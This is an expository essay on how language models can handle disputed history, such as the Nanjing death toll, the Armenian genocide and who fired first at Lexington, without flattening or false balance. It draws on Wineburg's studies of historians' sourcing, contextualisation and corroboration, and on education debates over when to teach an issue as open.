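# How language models should handle contested historical narratives without flattening or false balance

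## What is a contested historical narrative, and how can a model mishandle it?

A contested historical narrative is an account of past events that historians, states or communities dispute. They may dispute its facts, its causes, its labels or its moral judgement. People disagree, for example, about how many people Japanese troops killed at Nanjing in 1937 and whether to use the word "genocide" for the fate of the Ottoman Armenians in 1915. Teachers, museums and encyclopaedias have always had to decide how to present such events. People now also ask language models such as ChatGPT or Claude about them, often with no other account at hand.

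A model can make two opposite errors with a contested narrative, flattening and false balance. Flattening means presenting one account of a disputed matter as if it were the only one, or leaving out what people dispute. False balance means giving accounts equal standing when the evidence for them is very unequal. No blanket policy avoids both errors, because always giving a single account will flatten some questions and always giving two sides will make some falsehoods look credible.

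### The layers of a dispute

People who disagree about the past usually agree on much of it, so it helps to identify which part of an account they dispute.

- Whether something happened, and on what scale. China says that Japanese troops killed 300,000 people at Nanjing, while Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Issues regarding History*, accepts that killings of noncombatants occurred and considers the number difficult to determine.
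- What caused it. The usual Chinese name for the events at Nanjing implies systematic slaughter, whereas Askew (2004), in *New Research on the Nanjing Incident*, raises the argument that individual army units did much of the killing sporadically.
- What to call it. Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Events of 1915 and the Turkish-Armenian Controversy over History*, writes of immense suffering among Turks and Armenians alike and rejects the word "genocide".
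- How to judge it. Were the American industrialists of the late nineteenth century "Captains of Industry" or "Robber Barons"? James McPherson, writing in 2003 as president of the American Historical Association, called both stereotypes.
- How to commemorate it. The second Trump administration dismantled panels that mentioned slavery at the President's House in Philadelphia, according to two critics of its policy, Boris and Ahlberg (2026), in *Who Will Tell America's 250-Year Story?*

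A disagreement on one layer can come from another. For example, Askew traces much of the spread between estimates of the Nanjing death toll, a factual question, to differences in definition. "Nanjing" can mean the Safety Zone (a few square kilometres inside the walls that foreign residents ran as a refuge), the walled city, the city with its suburbs, or the city with six surrounding counties. A few writers extend it as far as Shanghai, 320 kilometres away. A wider area also means an earlier starting date, because the army reached the outlying places first.

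Then a historian has to decide who counts as a victim. Some writers include Chinese soldiers who died in the fighting. Others exclude even men in civilian clothes whom the Japanese executed, arguing that most were disguised soldiers and that executing them was legal. The method of counting matters too. A historian who demands a document or a reliable witness for every death will get a low total, while one who adds up every account will get a total that the primary sources cannot support. Two people can therefore read the same documents and publish very different figures without contradicting each other.

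Askew thinks that many of the disagreements would disappear if historians agreed on definitions. That may be optimistic, since people sometimes choose a definition for the total it yields. Askew observes that a narrow enough boundary would leave no massacre to count, and that no reputable historian draws it that way. In *The Nanking Atrocity*, Fujiwara ties Japanese denial to the present political aim of letting the country become a military power again without guilt about the last war. The choice of name can also reflect a writer's view of the events. Askew uses "Nanjing Incident" as the more neutral term, while *A Sino-Japanese Controversy* treats the rival names (Massacre, Atrocity, Incident) as a sign of much larger differences in how writers portray what happened.

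### Who disagrees with whom

Historians routinely disagree. The American Historical Association's *Statement on Standards of Professional Conduct* (2023) acknowledges that they can differ vehemently even about basic facts, and treats this as a source of the discipline's vitality: "Multiple, conflicting perspectives are among the truths of history." The association holds that every work of history has a point of view, because the record is fragmentary and everyone reads it from a particular perspective. But it does not conclude that all interpretations are equally valid. Historians may not invent evidence or omit evidence that runs counter to their interpretation.

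States and communities have other reasons to disagree, and their disputes often differ from those of historians. One example is the dispute over whether to call what happened to the Armenians in 1915 a genocide. Turkey's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Statements by Authorities of Some Countries* (2024), called the events "a legitimate subject of debate" and cited the European Court of Human Rights in support. The court's best-known ruling on the subject, *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), protected a speaker's freedom to reject the word "genocide" but did not decide whether the word fits. The word is standard among genocide scholars, and Newsweek's *Why Scholars Say Armenian Genocide Was Genocide But Obama Won't* named Turkish scholars who want their country to accept it. President Obama avoided the word, but the United States government adopted it in 2021. In April 2026, Turkey's Ministry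 of Foreign Affairs was still accusing foreign politicians of exploiting the issue, in *Statements by Authorities of Some Countries on the Events of 1915*. Anyone who judged the research by the diplomatic dispute would think scholars far more divided than they are.

The reverse also happens. Historians argued over the robber barons without any government having a stake in the result.

The two kinds of dispute overlap in the case of Nanjing, though less than is often assumed. In 2006 the Chinese and Japanese governments set up a joint study with ten historians from each country, which published its report in 2010. According to AFP's *New study on Nanking fails to bridge Japan, China history divide*, both sides agreed that Japan had waged a war of aggression, but they disagreed on the death toll. The Chinese side held to more than 300,000, the finding of a 1947 war crimes tribunal in Nanjing,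 while the Japanese side listed estimates of 20,000, 40,000 and up to 200,000. AFP presented this as a failure. Merkel-Hess and Wasserstrom, in *A New Consensus on the Rape of Nanking*, thought that such coverage missed the bigger story, because historians appointed by both countries had agreed for the first time that the Japanese army committed atrocities and that Japanese aggression was the main cause of the war.

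The Chinese and Japanese publics are further apart than the two teams. In a paper for the United States Institute of Peace, the historian Tokushi Kasahara writes that Chinese students learn the figure of 300,000 as common knowledge, so hardly anyone in China questions whether it is exact, while some people in Japan call the massacre a lie. Remembrance is also a diplomatic matter. When China held its annual ceremony in December 2025, during a crisis with Japan over Taiwan, The Star's *China holds low-key Nanjing Massacre memorial despite Japan tensions* (2025) focused on how quiet the event was and on President Xi Jinping's absence.

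Communities can also reject a settlement their own government made. In December 2015, Japan and South Korea declared that they had "finally and irreversibly" resolved the issue of the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military exploited in wartime brothels. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs complains that a year later, a South Korean civic group put up a comfort woman statue facing the Japanese consulate in Busan.

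Finally, some people deny events that no historian doubts. In 1991, in response to public attempts to deny the Holocaust, the council of the American Historical Association declared, "No serious historian questions that the Holocaust took place." The existence of deniers today does not reopen the question of whether it happened.

### Flattening, sanitisation and false balance

Suppose that someone asks a model what happened in Nanjing in December 1937. All the answers below are invented.

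> Japanese troops captured Nanjing on 13 December 1937 and massacred 300,000 people over the following weeks.

This answer gets the event right but flattens the dispute over the death toll, because it gives the Chinese government's figure as if nobody had proposed another. Giving 40,000 with the same confidence would flatten it just as much. A vaguer answer, such as "Japanese troops killed many people in Nanjing", is also flattening, because it is true but doesn't tell the reader that the number is disputed.

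> Japanese forces took Nanjing, then the Chinese capital, in December 1937. The change of control brought hardship for residents, and the period remains a sensitive subject between the two countries.

This is sanitisation, which means mentioning an event but omitting or softening its well-documented harms. The answer leaves out the killing and looting, even though the Japanese government accepts that they occurred. Each statement in the answer is true, so a reader who checked them one at a time would find no error.

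> Some historians believe that Japanese troops massacred civilians in Nanjing, while others believe that the massacre is a fabrication. Both views have their supporters.

This is false balance. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that some Western academics reject the Chinese figure and put the death toll only in the tens of thousands, but that no reputable historian doubts the massacre itself. The invented answer wrongly presents the massacre as disputed among historians and omits their real disagreement about the number of dead.

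*Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) defines sanitisation in much the same way, and mentions euphemism and passive phrasing as typical methods. Its category of false balance is wider, and includes answers where the model gave opposing viewpoints at the user's request without concluding which is historically correct. That extension is debatable, because a student preparing for a debate may have a good reason to want exactly that, and a fair assessment would have to take the request into account.

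### Two senses of revisionism

In 2003 President George W. Bush and his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, accused critics of the Iraq war of "revisionist history", by which they seemed to mean deliberately falsifying the past for partisan ends. The historian James McPherson replied that "revision is the lifeblood of historical scholarship." Historians use the word to mean the normal revision of accounts in the light of new evidence, questions or arguments. Without it, McPherson wrote, Americans might still picture the years after their Civil War as the film *The Birth of a Nation* showed them, with the Ku Klux Klan as heroes. One reader objected, in a reply that the American Historical Association also published, that it was absurd to call all historians revisionists just because research goes on.

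Historians who revise an accepted account in good faith and people who distort established facts both reject that account, but their methods distinguish them. People who distort the facts present known forgeries as genuine, cite books for claims that those books contradict, mistranslate texts, or arrange statistics to fit a conclusion. Good-faith historians have to deal with the evidence against their revision.

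The word "revisionist" doesn't reliably distinguish scholarship from distortion. Holocaust deniers in the 1970s called themselves revisionists to gain the respectability of the word's scholarly sense. Askew writes that in the argument over Nanjing, by contrast, a historian who shows too much scepticism risks being branded a nationalist revisionist or a denier. Research on language models tends to use "revisionism" only for distortion. Ortu and colleagues, for instance, define it as reinterpreting or altering historical facts to serve political, ideological or cultural agendas.

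### How a language model is made and used

The first and largest stage of building a language model is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus of web pages, books and other writing. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is usually the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability, which is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

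Suppose seven out of ten sentences about the Nanjing death toll in a training corpus give 300,000 and two give 200,000. If nothing else in the sentences distinguishes them, the model gets the lowest average penalty by assigning those figures probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2. These probabilities reflect how often people wrote each figure. The quality of their evidence matters only to the extent that it affected what they wrote or how often others copied it.

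A pretrained model continues text, which is not yet the same as answering a question. Developers usually train it next on examples of good answers, and then comes preference tuning, which makes the model produce answers that human raters or a reward model score highly. In a common version, raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices, on the assumption that

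P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

When the scores are equal, raters should be equally likely to prefer either answer. They should prefer A about 73% of the time when it leads by one point and about 88% of the time when it leads by two. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, normally with a penalty for differing too much from the original model. The raters and the developer's instructions to them therefore partly determine what counts as a good answer about Nanjing.

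A model in use need not rely only on what it learned in training. With retrieval, a search system finds documents that seem relevant to the question and gives the model passages from them to use in its answer. A search for "events of 1915", the Turkish foreign ministry's phrase, is likely to bring up different pages from a search for "Armenian genocide". If the pages conflict, the model needs something like the historian's habits of asking who made a document and why (sourcing), reading it in light of its time (contextualisation) and checking it against others (corroboration).

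Researchers can seldom pay historians to read thousands of answers, so they often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' answers. The judge receives the question, the answer, scoring instructions and often a reference narrative, a written account to compare the answer with. Ortu and colleagues give their judges two reference narratives for each event, one factual and one revisionist. For the 1957 explosion of a Soviet nuclear waste tank at Kyshtym, the factual narrative describes contaminated villages and a cover-up, while the revisionist one describes a small industrial accident and dismisses reports of radiation as rumours or foreign lies. The judge first assesses whether an answer is closer to the factual narrative. If it is not, the judge grades it on a four-point scale: endorsement of the revisionist narrative, sanitisation, false balance, or mostly factual with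 flaws.

That scale does not measure flattening. An answer that only repeats the factual reference passes at the first step. This is reasonable for Kyshtym, but for the death toll at Nanjing it would reward a model for stating whichever figure the reference's writer chose.

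## How do historians weigh documents that disagree?

Historians seldom have a reference narrative to check an account against. They have documents, often by people who took part in the events and had reasons to describe them in a particular way. For a long time historians wrote little about how they draw conclusions from such documents, and one handbook attributed the ability to a "sort of sixth sense". Around 1990 Sam Wineburg, an educational psychologist, tried to find out how they do it by listening to historians as they read.

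### Eight historians and eight students

On 19 April 1775, British troops on their way from Boston to seize military stores at Concord met a company of armed colonists on the green at Lexington. Shooting broke out, eight colonists died, and the American Revolutionary War began. Each side said the other had fired first.

In *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), Wineburg gave eight historians and eight high school seniors eight short texts about a battle. He asked them to think aloud as they read and to rank the texts by trustworthiness. They also commented on pictures of the battle, and Wineburg covered that part of the study in *Historical Problem Solving* (1991).

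Only four of the historians were Americanists. The others included a medievalist and a specialist in Japan, and some remembered little about the Revolution beyond what they had learned at school. The students were strong, with an average SAT score of 1227 and four years of history classes. On a short quiz about the period, two students beat one of the historians.

In Wineburg's study, historians looked at who had written a text before reading it 98% of the time, while students did so 31% of the time. The historians ranked an extract from a school textbook as the least trustworthy of the eight texts, below a passage from a novel. A student with perfect grades ranked the same extract first because it was "just reporting the facts".

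In the textbook, "embattled farmers" barred the way, the "rebels" stood their ground, and the English then killed eight "patriots". Historians commented on this choice of words, and a medievalist pointed out that the colonists "are not rebels because that's in quotes". No student remarked on how the farmers became rebels and then patriots, or on how the wording invites the reader to blame the English without saying who fired first. The historians were looking for what Wineburg calls "subtext", meaning what an author was trying to achieve and what the writing reveals about the author's beliefs.

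The groups also differed in how well they kept track of where details came from. One student began by distrusting the novel, but by the last document its details had become part of his picture of the battle. An Americanist nearly made the same mistake. When he read that the colonists stood in "regular order", he remembered a similar description and leafed back to find it. He saw that it came from the novel, laughed, and said "Forget it!" A language model that picked up a detail in pretraining could make the student's mistake unless it can also recall where the detail came from.

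Wineburg likens the historians to prosecutors, who question witnesses and compare their testimony, and the students to jurors, who can only listen. Sixteen people are too few to show how historians in general read. But factual knowledge doesn't explain the gap between the groups well, since the medievalist could answer only a third of the quiz questions and still read much as the Americanists did.

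### Sourcing, contextualisation and corroboration

Wineburg (1998), in *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, lists sourcing, contextualisation and corroboration as the three practices he had identified in these recordings. In sourcing, historians ask who wrote a document, when and for whom, to judge what it is worth as evidence. In contextualisation, they work out where and when the document was written and the events took place. In corroboration, they check a detail against other documents before accepting it as fact. They also ask whether those documents are independent, because two writers who relied on the same informant count as one witness.

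Teachers often add close reading, which means paying attention to exactly what an author wrote and how. Cowgill and Waring (2017) treat it as a fourth skill in *Historical Thinking* and reprint all eight of Wineburg's Lexington texts, so anyone can try the exercise.

### Who fired first?

| Text | How the author knew | Who fired first |
|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement by 34 militiamen, 25 April 1775 | They were on the green | The British |
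| Letter by Joseph Warren, a leader of the Massachusetts colonists, 26 April 1775 | From sworn statements | The British |
| Diary of the British lieutenant John Barker, entry for 19 April 1775 | He was there | The colonists |
| *London Gazette*, 10 June 1775 | From letters by British commanders | The colonists |
| Diary of Ezra Stiles, president of Yale College, 21 August 1775 | From an account by the British major John Pitcairn, at third hand | Pitcairn believed it was the colonists |
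| Narrative by the British ensign Jeremy Lister, 1782 | He was there | The colonists |
| *April Morning*, a novel by Howard Fast, 1961 | Not a witness | Someone out of sight |
| School textbook, 1963 | Not a witness | Left unclear |

Of the six texts from the period, four blame the colonists and two blame the British. That count is weak evidence of who was at fault, because several of the writers had not seen the fighting. *Exploring Patterns of Historical Thinking through Eighth-Grade Students' Argumentative Writing* (Nokes, 2017) summarises research showing that some children towards the end of elementary school simply go with the majority when texts disagree.

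Sourcing rules out the novel and the textbook, since neither writer had firsthand knowledge. It also reduces the number of witnesses among the rest. Warren was writing a cover letter for sworn statements, so he doesn't count as a second witness alongside the militiamen. The *Gazette* drew on letters from three commanders. One of them, Lieutenant-Colonel Smith, had sent six companies ahead to Lexington, so he was probably repeating what others had told him. Pitcairn's account passed through a Mr Brown and then a governor before it reached Stiles. That leaves Barker, Lister and the militiamen as direct witnesses, plus Pitcairn's indirectly reported account.

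All of these witnesses had a side. The militiamen swore their statement six days after the fight, and the colonial leadership sent it to London to win support. Barker's diary was written closer to the event, and an officer has less reason to argue a case in a diary than in a public statement, although he could still deceive himself. Lister wrote seven years later, "to the best of my recollection", and could have absorbed other people's stories by then.

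The wording weakens the testimony further. The militiamen swore that nobody "in our company" had fired first "to our knowledge", and that their backs were turned to the troops when the shooting started. They could not have seen who fired, and their statement doesn't cover anyone outside the company. Pitcairn's account has a similar gap. He said he saw a gun behind a wall "flash in the pan", meaning that the priming powder burned without setting off the charge. He did not see the two or three other guns that then went off, but concluded that they were the colonists' because he could not believe that his own men had fired.

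Stiles noticed in 1775 that Pitcairn had not claimed to see the colonists fire first. He thought Pitcairn "a good man in a bad cause" and wrote that he would have believed him if he had made that claim.

Contextualisation helps explain why both sides cared so much about the first shot. In April 1775 the colonists had not yet declared independence. Warren addressed the people of Britain as "fellow subjects", professed loyalty to the king and blamed his ministers. The medievalist in Wineburg's study saw that this separated the crown from its government. A historian of Native Americans noticed that Warren also appealed to readers in the other colonies, by writing of Massachusetts and "her sister colonies". Such appeals worked best if the colonists were the injured party, and the British government needed the opposite story to justify killing its own subjects. Each side's account is therefore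 least reliable on who fired first, though that doesn't make either account wrong.

Corroboration is most useful where opponents agree, or where a witness admits something awkward for his own side. Both sides describe an armed company on the green, a British advance, and British fire that killed colonists. Barker wrote that the soldiers fired "without any orders" and were then too wild to hear any. Pitcairn also wrote that they fired without orders, and that he tried to stop them. British officers had little reason to invent a loss of control over their own troops. The British accounts also agree that a soldier was hurt, and three of the four add that Pitcairn's horse was hit. This suggests that some colonists fired at some point. The militiamen did not deny this, and swore only that they had not fired before the British did.

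The accounts disagree about where the colonists' shots came from. Barker wrote that they came from the people his troops were approaching, and Lister wrote that they came from a company that then ran behind a wall. The *Gazette* reported shots from behind a wall and from the meeting-house and other houses. In Pitcairn's account, the misfiring gun was behind a wall. The difference matters because a man behind a wall might not have belonged to the company.

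British soldiers killed about eight colonists at Lexington, probably without orders. The textbook's picture of farmers barring the way has little support. Wineburg goes slightly too far, though, in saying that neither side's accounts show the colonists standing their ground, since Lister recalled that they did not seem willing to disperse. We cannot tell from the documents who fired first. Both sides could have been honest if the first shot came from someone outside the company. Fast used something like this in his novel, but it is only a possibility.

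The uncertainty is limited to which side fired first. Naming either side would be flattening, while presenting the killing of the colonists as equally doubtful would be false balance.

### An expert without the background knowledge

Reconstructing a few minutes of fighting at Lexington is easier than working out what someone believed in a society with very different assumptions. For his 1998 study, Wineburg asked two historians to read seven documents for evidence of Abraham Lincoln's views on race. One had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War, while the other was an equally senior historian of the United States with a different specialism.

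Three of the documents were by Lincoln: a letter he wrote at 32, a reply to his rival Stephen Douglas in a debate at Ottawa, Illinois, and an 1862 address to free Black men about founding a colony in Central America. The others were Douglas's opening speech, two racist defences of slavery, and a piece by the abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison.

The specialist laid out the main issues within four minutes. He saw that Lincoln's position depended on how the Constitution, which allowed slavery, related to the natural rights in the Declaration of Independence. The second historian took 43 minutes to find his central point. He admitted confusion or ignorance 21 times, compared with seven for the specialist, and referred back to earlier documents 20 times, compared with three.

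The second historian's breakthrough came with the fifth document, in which John Bell Robinson claimed that God had intended Africans to be slaves. Wondering whether Lincoln also connected God with slavery, he went back to the debate and saw that Douglas had attributed to Lincoln the belief that God guaranteed equality. Lincoln's own reply appealed to the Declaration of Independence and to natural rights. Lincoln's early letter did mention God, but only as making the worst of human conditions tolerable, which the historian read as mercy towards the enslaved and not as a reason to keep them in their place. By moving back and forth between the documents, he reached an interpretation close to the one the specialist had started with.

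The specialist also admitted that he did not know what Lincoln meant in 1862 when he told his audience that it would be better to begin with people "capable of thinking like White men" than with those whom slavery had damaged. He suspected that Lincoln had simply equated "white" with "free", and proposed checking whether abolitionists of the time had put it differently. If they had used the same language, it would be less fair to single Lincoln out by the standards of his own day. The second historian called the phrase baffling and suspected that the extract left out too much to settle its meaning.

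In an earlier study by Wineburg and a colleague, fourteen college students training as teachers read the same documents. Some assumed Lincoln's words directly showed what he thought. Others noticed the contradictions but explained them with things from their own world, such as speech writers and spin doctors. Wineburg calls this presentism, or seeing the past through the present, and considers it everyone's natural state. The second historian at first treated a contradiction as a sign that he didn't yet understand the nineteenth century.

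The study had only two readers, so it cannot show how common this behaviour is among historians, and the difference in cross-references narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is useful because it shows, step by step, how a reader can get from confusion to a defensible view using the documents alone. Admitting ignorance does not make every reading acceptable, however. Wineburg insists that someone who found Lincoln's racial views harsher than Robinson's would be wrong, however clever the argument.

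### Can people learn to do this?

*Reading Like a Historian* (Reisman, 2012) is the best-known classroom test, with 236 eleventh-grade students in five San Francisco high schools. For six months, some classes used lessons in which students examined several conflicting documents, while comparison classes kept their usual teaching. The trial was a quasi-experiment, without random assignment, so some of the difference between the groups could come from their teachers or from the students themselves.

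In a typical 50-minute lesson, the teacher spent about ten minutes on background, the students worked on documents for thirty, and the class discussed them for the last ten. One lesson asked why the Homestead strike of 1892 turned violent. The worksheets named each skill, and Reisman simplified the language of many documents for weak readers. Critics worry that simplifying a document damages it as evidence, but many of these students could not have read the originals.

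The students who took the new lessons did better on all four of Reisman's measures: historical thinking, applying that thinking to contemporary issues, factual knowledge, and general reading comprehension. The gain in factual knowledge matters because teachers often fear that time spent on documents will leave students knowing less history.

The gains were uneven, however. Thurtell, a teacher who reported on a 2011 talk by Reisman in *How to Teach Students to Think Like Historians*, notes that students improved less at corroboration and contextualisation. Struggling readers outperformed their counterparts on three of the measures but not on transfer to other issues. Teachers used the new curriculum for 42% to 72% of class time, so using it more might have produced larger gains.

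Discussion was the weakest part. Reisman looked for stretches of at least four minutes in which students made at least three contributions and backed their claims with evidence. Only 32 to 54 minutes met this standard, out of 1,000 to 1,800 minutes of discussion. Most teachers did not question the documents enough or correct misconceptions. The better test results therefore came with very little sustained spoken argument about evidence.

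Software can teach some of the same skills. Britt and Aglinskas (2002), in *Improving Students' Ability to Identify and Use Source Information*, evaluated the Sourcer's Apprentice, a computer tutor for practicing sourcing and corroboration. Students who used it improved at all three of Wineburg's practices on new materials and wrote better essays than the comparison students. Some of the comparison students had studied the same content in textbook form, which makes it more likely that the practice with sources produced the improvement.

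People seem to learn little about weighing historical sources without deliberate teaching. In 2018 the Stanford Graduate School of Education reported on 127 students at state universities on the West Coast, from beginners to history majors who had completed at least five courses. In one task, students saw an early twentieth-century painting of the first Thanksgiving, in 1621, and were asked how useful it was as evidence of relations between the settlers and the Wampanoag. Only one of the 78 freshmen and sophomores pointed out the gap of three centuries and explained why it mattered. Among juniors and seniors, 20% did. Students were scored only on whether they gave this reason, so the results may have missed some who distrusted the painting on other grounds, but the time gap is a very basic reason to overlook.

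Their teachers may not have the skill either. When Cowgill and Waring repeated part of Wineburg's Lexington study, they replaced the historians with seven social studies teachers. The six students had all passed the Advanced Placement exam in American history, for which they had practised analysing documents. The teachers checked a document's source first on only three occasions, and made little of it. One noticed Barker's rank, said "That makes sense", and carried on reading. The students never checked the source first, and one thought Lister was a colonist until he reached the attribution at the end.

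Both groups were better at corroboration. They compared the accounts of the first shot, the casualties and the time of the battle, and none of them claimed to know for certain who had fired first. They did worse with the pictures. Five of the six students and three of the seven teachers chose a painting from 1886 as the most accurate. Two of the students chose it because it showed a bridge, but the only bridges in the documents are beyond Concord, which is a reason to doubt that the picture shows Lexington.

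This was a small study at one school, and none of the teachers was teaching the Revolution at the time. Some of its statistics are also unreliable. Cowgill and Waring report a significant difference in how often teachers and students described the pictures, but the test statistic they give is far too small for that. The transcripts are more informative and suggest that even history teachers can read a document from top to bottom without asking who wrote it.

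### Naming a source without using it

Students can learn to ask about a source without learning to use the answer when they interpret it. *Decoding How Undergraduate Students Contextualize History Documents* (DiCostanzo, Discenza and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 29 undergraduates in introductory courses. About 86% did some sourcing, usually by mentioning the document's date or author, but for many this was a routine step that didn't affect their interpretation. Only a fifth also considered matters such as the intended audience or the type of document.

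Some students could recite the right questions but still got the answers wrong. One picture showed a 1757 massacre, and a note with it named the artist as a nineteenth-century American illustrator. Some students guessed that the artist was French or British, and others gave the date of the massacre instead of the date of the picture. Only about a third used the note at all.

Nokes found a related problem among 427 eighth graders, who used seven of the Lexington texts to judge whether a painting of the battle was accurate. About 41% never mentioned a source. Another 39% criticised sources sensibly but did not use those criticisms in their arguments. One girl cited the novel as evidence that the British had fired first, and later wrote that novelists make events more or less dramatic. Only about 5% of the students used their evaluation of the sources to support an argument.

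The order of the test may have widened this gap, since the students wrote about the painting before anyone asked them which documents they trusted. They also took the test before their teachers had taught them historians' methods, so it measures their starting point rather than what teaching can achieve. Still, the gap is a reason not to give a student or a language model credit just for mentioning a source.

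Contextualisation is harder to turn into a routine because it depends on knowing things that are not in the document. *Strategies that promote historical reasoning and contextualization* (De La Paz, Wissinger and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of teaching it to 231 advanced students because earlier research had found that students struggle with it. Historians can get it wrong too. Two of those Wineburg interviewed, one of them in a pilot, took Stiles's use of the word "peasants" for the colonists as a sign of class contempt. By then the word could be an insult, but it could also simply mean people who worked the land. Wineburg leaves open which Stiles intended, and suggests that the two historians' reading was partly influenced by Marx, who wrote a century later.

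Perhaps the most troublesome mistake is to reject a source on suspicion instead of judging how far to trust it. Some of Nokes's students had learned that sources can be biased, and concluded that they should reject anyone involved in the events. They dismissed the eyewitnesses and trusted the textbook or even the novel, whose authors seemed to have no side. Others counted any sign of doubt against a text. One distrusted Stiles's diary "because he said he wasn't sure", although the most useful thing about the diary is that Stiles carefully separates what Pitcairn saw from what he assumed. One of Cowgill and Waring's teachers was wary of the passage from the novel because the narrator would have been upset by his father's death, apparently without noticing that the narrator was fictional.

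Taken further, this attitude leads to the view that nobody can know anything about the past. Nokes quotes an eighth grader from an earlier study who thought so because "there are only biased stories left". Every witness at Lexington was biased, but their accounts are enough to show that British soldiers killed the colonists on the green, and that their own officers had lost control of them.

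## When does a dispute call for several accounts, and when for one?

A careful reader can work through the Lexington documents in an afternoon and see which questions they leave open. Teachers and journalists rarely have that chance, but they still have to decide whether to present a dispute as open or give one answer, often on subjects they have never studied. A language model has to make the same decision. Philosophers of education have argued about how to make it since at least 1971.

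### Rules for the classroom

Charles Bailey proposed what philosophers now call the behavioural criterion: an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, gives the example of a 2014 assignment in which teachers in California asked eighth graders to examine whether the Holocaust happened or whether someone had invented it for political and financial gain. Because Holocaust deniers exist, Bailey's criterion would allow the assignment.

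The best-known alternative is the epistemic criterion, which the philosopher Michael Hand defended in 2008 and again in *Revisited* (2025). Hand took it from Robert Dearden, who wrote in 1981 that teachers may treat an issue as controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being "contrary to reason". Hand distinguishes directive teaching, which aims to persuade students that a claim is true or false, from non-directive teaching, which aims only to help them understand it. In Tillson's version, in *When to teach for belief* (2017), teachers should teach a claim as true if we know it is true, correct it if we know it is false, and otherwise present it as a possibility if it has enough support to be worth considering.

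Hand argues that schools should teach children to base their beliefs on evidence. A teacher who stayed neutral whenever people disagreed would teach them that agreement matters more than evidence. Tillson thinks that Hand's arguments fail, but accepts evidence as the criterion for claims where a false belief would do serious harm. He also points out that if neutral teaching differs from teaching a view as correct only in the teacher's intention, two teachers could behave identically in class while only one of them was doing something wrong. He therefore looks for differences in what teachers do, such as which answers they mark as incorrect.

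Other philosophers defend a political criterion, under which a teacher should take a side on a moral question only if the values of a liberal democracy already settle it. Hand objects that those values limit what a state may force people to do, whereas a teacher only recommends. *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a guide to an earlier paper by Hand, repeats his example of healthy eating, which schools rightly encourage although no government should enforce it. Anders and Shudak (2016) also point out in *Criteria for Controversy* that public values can reverse, as they did on divorce. A similar rule for history, with teachers following their government's official position, would work badly. American teachers would have treated the question of whether the Armenians suffered genocide as open until 2021 and as settled afterwards, although the evidence was the same.

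Anders and Shudak prefer to ask whether the authoritative experts in the relevant fields agree. The book reviewed in Education Next's *On Teaching Controversy* similarly argues that teachers should not stay neutral on questions, such as evolution, that divide the public but not the experts. Expert agreement is the easiest rule for a non-expert to apply, since finding out what historians think takes much less work than checking whether they are right, but it depends completely on the experts.

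### How questions open and close

Diana Hess, who studies how schools teach political disputes, calls a question settled if most people agree that one answer is well warranted, and open if it is a matter of live controversy. In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, she also separated empirical questions, which people can answer by systematic inquiry, from policy questions about what to do. For example, whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, but what to do about it is an open policy question.

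For political questions, Hess and her co-author Paula McAvoy favour a test of public prominence. As Jordan (2021), a teacher, summarises it in *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, a question is open if it appears on ballots, in courts, in party platforms or in legislatures. Discussing such questions as open prepares students for the debates they will face as citizens, even if one side argues badly. But Hess and McAvoy do not want teachers to reopen empirical questions that the evidence has settled, because students would then have to take seriously evidence that experts know to be false. Most disputes about what happened in the past are empirical, so a party that denied a massacre could win an election without changing whether the massacre happened.

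Teachers can treat a question as settled and still explain the losing side. Jordan notes that American students learn the arguments people once made for slavery, but their teachers don't generally ask them to decide whether slavery was justified. It is a mistake to call a question open and then steer people towards an answer. Joel Kushner, a teacher in Hess and McAvoy's study, asked students to deliberate on whether the United States should torture prisoners for information, and later realised that the materials he had chosen pushed them towards "no". Hess and McAvoy considered this a form of manipulation, though they recognised the democratic values behind it.

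A question can also pass from open to settled or back again, and Hess describes it as "tipping" while it does. Pace (2022), in *Learning to Teach Controversial Issues*, considers it vital for teachers to work out where a question stands. One example is whether Thomas Jefferson fathered children with Sally Hemings, a woman he enslaved. Her son Madison said so in 1873, but for most of the twentieth century Jefferson's leading biographers rejected the claim. In 1997 the legal scholar Annette Gordon-Reed showed that historians had dismissed Madison's testimony while accepting weaker denials from Jefferson's white family. A year later, a DNA test linked a descendant of Hemings's youngest son to the male line of the Jeffersons. The test could not distinguish Thomas from his male relatives, but together with the documents it persuaded most historians. A teacher in 1997 had good reason to present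 both views, but today a single account is more accurate, with a note on what the DNA cannot prove.

### Balance in the newspapers

Many journalists follow a simpler rule and give the conflicting sides of a dispute roughly equal attention. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined how this affected coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. They sampled 636 of 3,543 news articles from 1988 to 2002, leaving out opinion pieces and letters. Of the sampled articles, 340 dealt with whether humans were contributing to the warming.

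| How the article treated the human contribution | Share of the 340 articles |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes | 52.65% |
| Both views, with the emphasis on a human contribution | 35.29% |
| Mainly doubts about a human contribution | 6.18% |
| A human contribution only | 5.88% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought that articles giving both views but emphasising the human contribution to global warming came closest to the science. Most coverage in 1988 and 1989 had that emphasis. This changed around 1990, when the subject became more political and a small group of sceptics became regular sources. Boykoff and Boykoff cite earlier research suggesting that reporters quote someone who disputes a scientific claim because they seldom have the time or expertise to check it.

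Boykoff and Boykoff judged the articles against the consensus of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, and this standard is open to criticism. In 1990 the panel wrote that the warming up to then could be largely natural, and it did not report a "discernible" human influence until 1995. Some of the balanced articles from the early 1990s may therefore have represented the science fairly, though by 2002 this defence no longer applied.

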